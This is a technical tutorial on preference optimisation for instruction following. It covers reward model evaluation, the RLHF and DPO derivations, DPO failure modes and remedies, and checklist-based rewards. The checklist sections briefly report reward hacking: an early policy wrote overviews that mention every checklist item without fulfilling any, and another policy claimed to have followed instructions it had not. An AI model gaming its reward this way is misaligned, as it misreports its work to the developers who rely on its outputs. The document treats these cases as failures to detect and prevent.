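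4. Paraphrase or reorder responses without changing which constraints they meet, then compare how far the scores move with the usual drop for a violation. If a harmless paraphrase moves the score by 0.5 and a broken word limit lowers it by 0.3, the assistant will often gain more from rewording a response than from shortening it.

5. Generate 16 responses to each of a new set of prompts with the assistant that is to be trained, and keep the one with the highest score. Check with verifiers and people whether these choices meet more constraints than a random selection. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between average scores on RewardBench 2 and average results from this kind of selection on seven other benchmarks, although the link was weaker for IFEval.

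6. Run a short reinforcement learning trial before committing to a long one. In trials with 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores identified the poor ones but did not separate the decent from the best. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results when they came from a different model family or fine-tuning lineage from the assistant's. A developer may therefore do better to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model, starting from the assistant's own lineage, than to download the model itself.

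## Optimising the assistant with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning against a reward model and DPO on preference pairs have the same objective, and the DPO loss follows from that objective in a few lines of algebra.

### The RLHF objective

For each prompt *x*, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both quantities are averages over responses sampled from the policy. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)], where π_ref is the reference model. It is zero when the two models match, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely generates. The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence.

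Suppose that the reference model keeps within 50 words in 20% of its explanations of vaccines. A response earns a reward of 2 if it keeps within the limit and 0 if it doesn't. Policies that obey more often would score as follows:

| Responses that obey | Average reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
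| 93% | 1.86 | 1.26 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.20 |

At β = 1, the best policy obeys 65% of the time. Obeying every time earns the most reward, but the penalty for drift is so large that this policy scores slightly below one with no training. At β = 0.5, the penalty is smaller and the best policy obeys 93% of the time.

A general formula gives the best policy for any reward:

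π_opt(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) over every possible response. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example at β = 1, obedient responses contribute 0.2 × e² = 1.48 to the sum and the others contribute 0.8, so *Z* is 2.28 and the obedient share is 1.48 / 2.28, or 65%.

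To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to give the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π_opt(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Putting this into the objective makes the reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt. The maximum is β log *Z*(*x*), which is the 0.82 in the table.

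Only the ratio of reward to β matters in this formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that works with one reward model may be far too low for another whose scores are more spread out.

The formula also magnifies a reward model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives slightly more credit for extra detail than for obedience, and so scores the overlong explanations 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the best policy would then obey only about 3% of the time, down from 20%. The KL penalty limits good and bad changes alike, so it can't make up for a reward model that scores the wrong response higher.

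### One training step with PPO

No one can add up *Z*(*x*) over every possible response, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error. The InstructGPT team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. One step works roughly like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a single score.
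3. The training program compares the policy's log-probability for each token with the reference model's, and subtracts β times the difference.
4. A separate network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from the text so far.
5. PPO makes tokens more probable if the result was better than predicted and less probable if it was worse. It also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, which keeps the steps small.

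Suppose β is 0.1 and the value function predicts 0.5 for the vaccine prompt. The policy generates the 45-word explanation, which scores 1.2. Its log-probability is 3 higher than under the reference model, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 0.9. This is higher than predicted, so PPO makes the response more likely. If the policy instead generates the 82-word explanation, with a score of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1, the net reward is 0.3. This is lower than predicted, so PPO makes that response less likely.

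Ouyang and colleagues initialised the value function from the reward model. They also shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. The shift does not change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every response's score.

When reinforcement learning lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, the InstructGPT team found that mixing in GPT-3's original training text, through a separate term in the objective, worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. With a suitable weight, the added term reversed the losses on the two tests that the team used for tuning and lowered the reward only slightly. Raising the KL coefficient β substantially lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results.

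### Deriving the DPO loss

PPO needs a reward model, a value function and a constant supply of new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without all of them. Their derivation starts from the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward through the best policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π_opt(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

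Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response *y*_w to the rejected response *y*_l is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and it disappears from the difference. The probability becomes

σ(β log[π_opt(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log[π_opt(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)])

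This expression contains neither a reward model nor the sum that no one can compute. The last step is to put the policy being trained, π, in place of π_opt and adjust it until the observed labels are as probable as possible. That means minimising

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)])

This has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, with β log[π / π_ref] in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They proved that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, DPO can represent any reward function in this way, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

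*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares direct preference optimisation to supervised learning, because the policy trains directly on labelled data. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

The two methods share an optimum but can behave differently during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the DPO loss includes the KL constraint implicitly through the reference model. PPO measures the policy's drift from the reference model on responses the policy currently generates, while DPO compares the two models only on responses in the dataset. Under DPO, the policy can therefore drift on other responses without directly affecting the loss.

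The labels also affect how well β limits drift. If people prefer one kind of response 69% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.8, and widening the gap further raises the loss. If a verifier always labels the same kind of response as chosen, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training has no natural stopping point. For pairs built from verifiers, keeping the policy close to the reference model therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps.

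### The same loss can hide a falling probability

Take the vaccine pair at β = 0.1. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin between the implicit rewards is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, suppose that the log-probability of the 45-word chosen response has risen by 5 and that of the 82-word rejected response has fallen by 3. The margin is

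0.1 × [5 − (−3)] = 0.8

and the loss is 0.37. The chosen response is now about 148 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is about 20 times less likely.

Now suppose that both log-probabilities have fallen, the chosen response's by 3 and the rejected response's by 11. The margin is

0.1 × [−3 − (−11)] = 0.8

The loss is again 0.37, although the chosen response is about 20 times *less* likely than before training. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. Some of these may be good 48-word explanations and others may be too long or off topic, but the loss for this pair is the same either way.

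The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A 45-word explanation has perhaps 60 tokens, so a fall of 3 means each has become only about 5% less likely on average. The assistant doesn't need to reproduce one particular explanation, but the fall becomes a problem if other obedient responses lose probability too.

As in reward model training, each update shrinks as the margin grows. Its size is proportional to β × (1 − σ(margin)), which is 0.05 at the start and 0.031 at a margin of 0.8. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

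### Identical openings cancel

A language model computes the log-probability of a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that both responses begin with the same text *s*, after which the chosen one continues with *a* and the rejected one with *b*. The difference between their log-probabilities is

[log π(*s* | *x*) + log π(*a* | *x*, *s*)] − [log π(*s* | *x*) + log π(*b* | *x*, *s*)] = log π(*a* | *x*, *s*) − log π(*b* | *x*, *s*)

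The terms for *s* cancel for both the trained model and the reference model, so the loss depends only on how likely each continuation is given the opening.

This can make a pair very precise. If the rejected response is the 45-word explanation with 37 more words added to the end, the probabilities of the shared 45 words cancel. The loss then compares the probability of stopping there with the probability of adding the 37 words.

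Text that the responses share after their first difference does not cancel in the loss, because the model computes its probability from different preceding text. For example, a prompt may require the word "antibodies" where the rejected response has "immune proteins". The sentences that follow still affect the loss, even if they are identical in both responses.

Cancellation also means that the pair doesn't directly train the model to keep the opening likely. The opening's probability can still change, because the same parameters produce every part of the response.

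### Evidence that chosen responses lose probability

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses while training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback pairs. Under DPO, both log-probabilities fell, and that of the rejected responses fell faster, as in the second example above. Probability was therefore moving to responses outside the data.

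The team made the conditions extreme so that the effect would be easy to see. It trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 1% of the dataset, at 50 times Rafailov and colleagues' default learning rate. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how far probabilities fall in an ordinary run.

Cho and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the loss. In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would increase its log-probability by only 0.92. Cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.001 lowers its log-probability by 4.6, and this decrease has no limit as the probability approaches zero. DPO can therefore reach a very low loss just by making the rejected response less likely.

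Real responses have much smaller probabilities than 0.4, so the chosen one has more room to rise than in this illustration. Similarity between the responses probably matters more in practice. The two explanations of vaccines share much of their vocabulary, so an update that makes one less likely will often make the other less likely too. Developers therefore have reason to closely watch pairs in which one response is a minimal correction of the other, even though identical openings cancel.

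### Remedies

One remedy, DPO+NLL, adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant α. This directly raises the chosen response's probability, but the added term can easily outweigh the DPO loss. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes that probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. In the small Qwen experiment, DPO+NLL pushed the probabilities of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference.

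DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the chosen response is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The penalty is zero otherwise, so the policy can still lower the loss mainly by making the rejected response less likely.

Cho and colleagues propose bounded DPO (BDPO), which limits how much a falling rejected response can help. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

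λ × π(*y*_l | *x*) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)

With λ = 0.5, this mixture can never fall below half the reference model's probability, so making the rejected response less likely can add at most 0.69 to the difference in log-probabilities. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

The table applies three of the losses to the earlier examples, with β = 0.1. The constant of 5 for the DPOP penalty is only an illustration.

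| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | DPO loss | DPOP loss | BDPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +5 | −3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| −3 | −11 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.82 |

DPO gives the last two rows the same loss. Under the other methods, the policy that made both responses less likely has a higher loss than before training. Cho and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair, if every step lowers the BDPO loss, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, which is half at λ = 0.5.

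They then compared the methods on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback. The scores are averages of strict and loose accuracy, measured both per constraint and over all constraints:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

BDPO scored highest with both models, beating DPO by 1.9 points with the smaller one and 1.6 with the larger. On strict all-constraints accuracy, it led DPO by 2.6 points with both models, or about 14 of the 541 prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. Encouragingly, BDPO also beat DPO at every value of λ the team tried with the smaller model.

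UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset. Better pairs seem to offer larger gains than a better loss. Kim and colleagues gained about five points on IFEval with ordinary DPO just by choosing pairs with a larger contrast. Developers who see chosen responses losing probability have good reason to try BDPO, but if the pairs lack information about constraints, BDPO can't supply it.

### Consistency across reworded prompts

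A policy can pass a test prompt and fail a slightly different version of it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, IFEval++, expands each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten, made up of the original and nine "cousin prompts". Three cousins reword the original, three add a compatible constraint, and three slightly change the constraint or task.

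For example, one original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. One reworded version asks for a "blog-style article" of the same length, and another asks for around 450 words. A third keeps the 400-word minimum and also asks for plain text with blank lines between paragraphs. The verifier ignores such added constraints and checks only the original ones.

The measure, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which the model passes all ten prompts. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, using strict scoring. The table gives four of the results:

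| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

The drop is partly because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. It actually did so in 78.4%, so its failures cluster in certain groups, as they would if some constraints were hard for the model however they are worded.

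Changes to the prompt caused more failures than randomness did for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Given the same prompt ten times with random sampling, the model passed every time on 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten cousins. Some models were particularly weak on word counts. On prompts with a word-count constraint, Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% accuracy to 40.0% on reliable@10.

The team also tried to improve consistency through training. Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered reliable@10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on about 6,600 other cousin prompts, with responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had passed the verifiers, raised the score from 34.8% to more than 45%. The training and test prompts were derived from the same IFEval prompts, and the team removed only exact matches, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

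In an exploratory experiment on the same prompts, DPO scored lower than supervised fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses caused this. A response that fails one constraint may still satisfy others, and penalising it too strongly could discourage what it did right.

A simpler possible explanation is how the team chose the rejected responses. These also came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the team picked one at random from those that failed the verifiers, or the longest response if none failed. Llama had passed all ten repeated attempts on 85.6% of the original prompts, so failures were probably scarce. In that case, many pairs would have contained two responses that passed the verifiers, with the shorter one labelled as better.

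DPO also used the same learning rate as supervised fine-tuning, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which may not suit both methods. The result is a warning about carelessly constructed rejected responses, but it gives little reason to think that DPO with well-built pairs would fail to improve consistency.

### The Index SLM recipe

Bilibili's small chat model, Index-1.9B-Chat, is an example of an ordinary DPO run. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned it on fewer than 100,000 demonstrations. They then applied DPO with these settings:

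| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | More than 100,000, covering writing, instruction following and safety |
| β | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶, decreasing along a cosine curve |
| Passes through the data | One |

Both β and the learning rate match Rafailov and colleagues' defaults. One pass at a low learning rate keeps the policy fairly close to the reference model, which is a sensible precaution when many labels are clear-cut.

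The team listed length control as a success but gave no separate score for it. On its own 3-point test of more than 300 prompts, instruction following rose only from 2.143 to 2.178, while writing improved more, from 2.469 to 2.593. Knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. The team calls this essentially unchanged, but the drop is almost three times the gain in instruction following. Because the test is small, both changes may mean little.

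For the safety pairs, the team first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses and the fine-tuned model's own answers as the rejected ones. The model assigned the human refusals very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The team solved this by using a system prompt to make the model write the refusals itself. The same approach could work for constraints. If the assistant can already write a 45-word explanation when a prompt stresses the limit, that explanation probably works better as the chosen response than one written by a person or a stronger model.

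### Choosing between PPO and DPO

Published comparisons do not settle which method is better for teaching models to obey constraints. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries by trained models with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. The study's models had at most 6 billion parameters, and its tasks were movie reviews, summaries and general dialogue. But Cho and colleagues, citing three studies from 2024, say that DPO models often perform worse than those trained with conventional RLHF. The choice therefore depends mainly on what the developer already has.

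Before using either method, it is worth checking how often the fine-tuned assistant already meets each constraint, by sampling perhaps 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts. The optimal policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, and PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. If almost no response meets a constraint, the assistant probably needs more demonstrations first.

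DPO is usually the better starting point for a developer who has good preference pairs but no reliable reward model. The pairs should come from the assistant itself if possible. When they come from other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the assistant on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model.

PPO is worth the extra effort when a reward model reliably detects broken constraints and the developer has many unlabelled prompts. The IF-RewardBench results showed that few reward models are this reliable on complicated prompts, and optimising a policy against a weak one would mostly reinforce qualities other than obedience.

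A middle course is to repeat DPO in rounds, as SPaR does, with new pairs from the improved policy each time. These pairs contain the policy's current mistakes, including any that the previous round introduced. When programs can check every constraint, developers can also score responses with verifiers during reinforcement learning.

### What to monitor during training

In DPO, the loss and the margin can both improve while the chosen responses become less likely, so developers should plot the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately on held-out pairs. They should also sample new responses and measure the KL divergence on those, because the pairs cannot show which other responses have become more likely.

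For PPO, the most useful plot shows the average reward alongside the share of new responses that verifiers or people judge to meet their constraints. The two should rise together, and a widening gap between them is the clearest sign of reward hacking.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO loss falls, the chosen log-probability falls steeply and fewer new responses obey | Probability is moving to poor responses outside the pairs | A lower learning rate, BDPO, or new pairs from the current policy |
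| The reward rises but obedience does not | The reward model favours some other quality | Better training data for the reward model |
| Obedience rises only on constraint types in the training data | The policy has learned particular templates | More types of constraint |
| Obedience rises but scores on general tests fall | The policy has drifted too far, or the data are too narrow | An earlier checkpoint, or a mixture that includes older training data |

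The test prompts should include groups of variants of the same prompt as well as single prompts. Testing ten versions of each of 50 prompts takes no more computation than testing 500 separate prompts, and it shows whether the assistant obeys "at most 50 words" but misses "no more than 55". Developers can then keep the checkpoint that best obeys the constraints in these prompts, provided that its general abilities haven't declined. This checkpoint will often come earlier in training than the one with the lowest loss.

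## Scoring each requirement separately with checklists

PPO and DPO teach a constraint only as well as their scores or labels reflect it, and most reward models give a whole response a single score. A checklist separates an instruction's requirements into yes/no questions. A judge model or a verifier grades the response on each question, and a formula combines the grades. Many recent papers call such a list a rubric.

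### How a checklist can reverse an overall verdict

Suppose that a judge model rates the two vaccine explanations for overall quality. It gives the 45-word one 84 out of 100 and the 82-word one 91, because the longer one is more informative. The longer explanation would become the chosen response, although it breaks the word limit. Grading by requirement might give these scores instead:

| Requirement | Weight | 45-word response | 82-word response |
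|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how vaccines work | 100 | 85 | 98 |
| At most 50 words | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Formal tone | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| Weighted average | | 93.2 | 61.5 |

The shorter explanation now wins by more than 30 points.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses why an overall score can hide a broken constraint. It writes the gap in overall quality between two responses as αΔ + *Z*, where Δ is the gap on one requirement, α is the weight the judge implicitly gives that requirement, and *Z* is the contribution of everything else. If α is 0.1 for the word limit, the 45-word explanation gains 10 points for obeying the limit but loses 17 on other qualities, so it scores 7 points lower than the other response.

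A checklist has weights too, but the developer can see and change them. In the table, the 82-word explanation scores 13 points higher on an item of weight 100 and 100 points lower on the word limit, so it would win only if the limit's weight fell below 13.

Separate grades can also be less noisy. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) showed in *Soft-SVeRL* that if a judge's errors on *K* items are independent, the variance of the average grade is at most 1/(4*K*), compared with up to 1/4 for a single yes/no verdict. One judge's errors are rarely independent, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging also gives partial credit, so training can reward incomplete responses. The 82-word explanation still scores 61.5 points, where a strict pass/fail rule would give it zero. By this analysis, checklists should help most when overall verdicts are noisy and the judge seldom passes an item that the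 response failed.

### Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to build preference pairs. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although the training step is DPO.

The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat and had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist for each. Asking directly for a checklist tends to produce a restatement of the instruction, so they first had four smaller models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction. The large model then used these flawed responses to list the ways a response could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. For the vaccine prompt, a response that lists vaccine brands might lead to the item "Does the text explain the mechanism?",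 which a paraphrase of the prompt could miss.

In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the team preferred the checklists based on candidate responses 56% of the time and the direct ones 38%. The clearest difference was that 90% of items from candidate responses tested only one thing, compared with 68% of direct ones.

The assistant to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model acted as judge, grading each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 sampled grades to reduce randomness. Where the judge was confident that code could check an item exactly, it also wrote a verifier program. The verifier gave 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the team averaged this score with the judge's grade. If the judge miscounted and gave the 82-word explanation 80 for length, the verifier's 0 would lower the score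 for that item to 40. Averaging reduces the effect of a wrong grade from the judge, but it also lets that grade distort the result of a correct verifier. Unlike AutoIF, the method does not test its verifiers on sample responses.

Finally, the team kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single item, labelled the response with the higher weighted average as chosen, and ran DPO for two passes. Because the filter and the label use different quantities, a large gap on a lightly weighted item can get a pair into the dataset even when the response that failed that item is labelled as chosen.

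### What checklist training improved

The table compares checklists with other ways of choosing preference pairs for the same instructions. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM are reward models. "Judge alone" uses the same 72-billion-parameter model and 25 grades per response, but no checklist. The IFEval and FollowBench columns give all-constraints accuracy, with strict scoring for IFEval. The AlpacaEval column gives the win rate.

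| Source of the pairs | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 37.6 |
| Judge alone | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |

The comparison with the judge alone is the most informative because both methods use the same grading model. Adding checklists raised scores by 3.7 points on IFEval, 5.0 on FollowBench and 8.0 on InFoBench.

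RLCF raised the untrained assistant's strict IFEval score by 0.1 points, less than one prompt out of 541. Viswanathan and colleagues describe RLCF as the only method that improved every benchmark, but on IFEval that claim depends mainly on loose scoring, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.3%. Training on Skywork's pairs also raised the loose score slightly, to 75.8%, but lowered the strict score by 4.5 points. Much of that drop probably came from added opening lines, closing lines or font markings, which loose scoring ignores. These additions can't explain all the damage, since Skywork's pairs also lowered the FollowBench score.

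Checklists helped most when a FollowBench prompt had many constraints. With one constraint, the share of fully obedient responses rose from 87.4% to 88.6%, and with five, from 54.4% to 61.8%. Among the types of constraint, the largest gain was on content constraints, such as asking an economic analysis to consider inflation as well. The rate for these rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists but fell to 52.8% with Skywork's pairs.

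Skywork improved general chat more than checklists did, gaining 11.3 points on AlpacaEval compared with 2.7, although controlling for length halves the difference. Checklists also do not replace fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, RLCF raised the FollowBench rate from 38.8% to 51.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8%.

### Why a more accurate reward model can supervise obedience worse

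On RewardBench, Skywork's scores matched the preferred label on 89.9% of difficult chat pairs and 98.1% of reasoning pairs, while checklist scores matched it on 80.7% and 88.5%. Yet training on Skywork's preference pairs made the assistant worse at following constraints.

Part of the answer is that the benchmark and the training data contain different mixes of pairs. For example, a reward model might judge 98% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 40% of pairs decided by a constraint, while a checklist judges 88% of the ordinary pairs and 80% of the constraint pairs correctly. If constraints decide 5% of the benchmark's pairs, the reward model would score 95% and the checklist 88%. If they decide half of the training pairs, the reward model would label 69% correctly and the checklist 84%.

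Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores, which matters when a developer keeps only the pairs with the largest gaps. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense". Skywork scored two good sentences about forests 33.1 and 8.0, although both complied. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it scored a correct translation 25.5 and a string of multilingual nonsense 0.0. A filter based on these gaps would treat the two pairs as almost equally informative, although the first pair contains no information about following the instruction. The checklist judge gave the two sentences 97.3 and 96.6, and the two translations 95.2 and 0.0. Without the checklist, the judge gave both translations 100.

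These results don't show that every reward model is worse than a checklist. Both reward models in the comparison predate Skywork-Reward-V2, which did much better than most other models on RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions.

Checklists can have the same problem. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, compared reward models that write a rubric and then grade against it. Among the models that judge responses in pairs, the most accurate produced a policy that claimed to have followed the instructions and scored below the untrained model on IFEval. In a separate experiment, they trained their own rubric writer to predict preferences better, which raised its accuracy, but its rubrics agreed less with experts' rubrics.

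### Costs and failures

Grading each item 25 times took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while DPO training took about three hours on the same hardware. Using five grades per item reduced the grading time to 40 hours. The results on IFEval and InFoBench were about as good, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for content and situation constraints. Fewer grades may be enough for clear requirements, with the full 25 kept for ambiguous ones.

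Early versions of the method also led to reward hacking. The assistant sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, perhaps because an overview can mention every item without fulfilling any of them. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a universal requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. This requirement covers whether the response directly addresses the request without excessive or off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context. When a checklist has few other items, it strongly affects the total score.

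Checklist scores agreed with only 71.4% of RewardBench's safety labels, against 93.0% for Skywork. This is unsurprising, since a checklist drawn from a harmful request will mostly list what a compliant answer should contain, and a refusal fails those items. The team says RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

### A reward model for single constraints

A small model trained to grade one constraint at a time would avoid most of the cost of running a large judge, but training it requires labels for individual constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get these labels without having people or a stronger model grade anything.

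They had GPT-4o add five constraints to each of 3,000 instructions, then made five prompts from each result, with one constraint in the first, two in the second and so on. The model answered every prompt. If constraint *k* is a formal tone, the answer to the prompt with *k* constraints becomes a positive example of formality, and the answer to the prompt without it becomes a negative one. These are pseudo-labels because they come from how the team made the data, and nobody has checked each one.

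As with MuSC's pairs, a label is wrong when a response meets a constraint by accident, for example when a model writes a formal explanation without being told to. The team had three students rank the responses in 50 groups by how many constraints each one met, and their rankings matched the expected order with a Kendall correlation of 0.94. This is encouraging, but it tests the order of whole responses more directly than the individual labels.

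The team also labelled the training data by hand and trained a second reward model on those labels. It was 86.1% accurate on held-out examples, compared with 85.3% for the model trained on pseudo-labels, so human labels added little for this task.

During reinforcement learning, programs check the constraints that code can verify, and the reward model estimates the probability that a response meets each of the others. The reward is the average of these scores. The policy learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it needs no value function.

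Ren and colleagues compared five sources of reward for the constraints that programs can't check. This table shows four of them, used to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The times are for ranking one group of responses to a prompt with five constraints.

| Source of reward | IFEval (loose) | FollowBench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.7 | 41.7 | |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 7B | 65.6 | 39.4 | 0.4 s |
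| Per-constraint reward model, 7B | 71.7 | 49.1 | 0.3 s |
| QwQ-32B, one verdict per response | 69.9 | 45.8 | 35.7 s |
| QwQ-32B, one verdict per constraint | 72.5 | 51.1 | 37.1 s |

Scoring the constraints separately helped with both a small reward model and a large judge. The judge still produced the best policy, but the small model came close and was more than 100 times faster. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, replaced the reward model's probabilities with yes/no verdicts, and IFEval accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.9%. The verdicts probably did worse because they can't distinguish a slightly informal response from a very informal one. Removing the programs lowered accuracy more, to 67.5%.

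### Rubric-based training in 2026

Later methods improved on RLCF's weak result on strict IFEval. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same assistant and DPO, but trained the models that supply the rubrics and the verdicts. Accuracy reached 76.0%, up from RLCF's 72.6%.

The strongest result comes from Amazon. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained a model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, one of them devoted to instruction following. They used two datasets in that stage:

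- 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six constraints that Python functions can check
- 13,000 conversations, averaging 6.1 turns, in which a model playing the user adds instructions, revises earlier ones and tries to make the assistant fail

The conversations have an average of 2.7 rubric items for the final response. Programs check the items they can, and a judge model checks the rest. A response earns a positive reward only if it meets every item. The team removed prompts that the policy already passed more than 80% of the time and those that a strong model failed in all four attempts. It then ran 90 steps of GRPO, with 16 responses to each prompt.

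| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |

MultiChallenge tests long conversations. *AdvancedIF* (2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name, which uses expert-written rubrics for complex prompts, conversations and system prompts. The gains are large for a model that was already strong, and its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions barely fell. The gains on IFEval and IFBench probably come mostly from the Python checks. The gains on MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF are better evidence for judged rubrics, but Chang and colleagues did not run the same stage with a single overall score for comparison.

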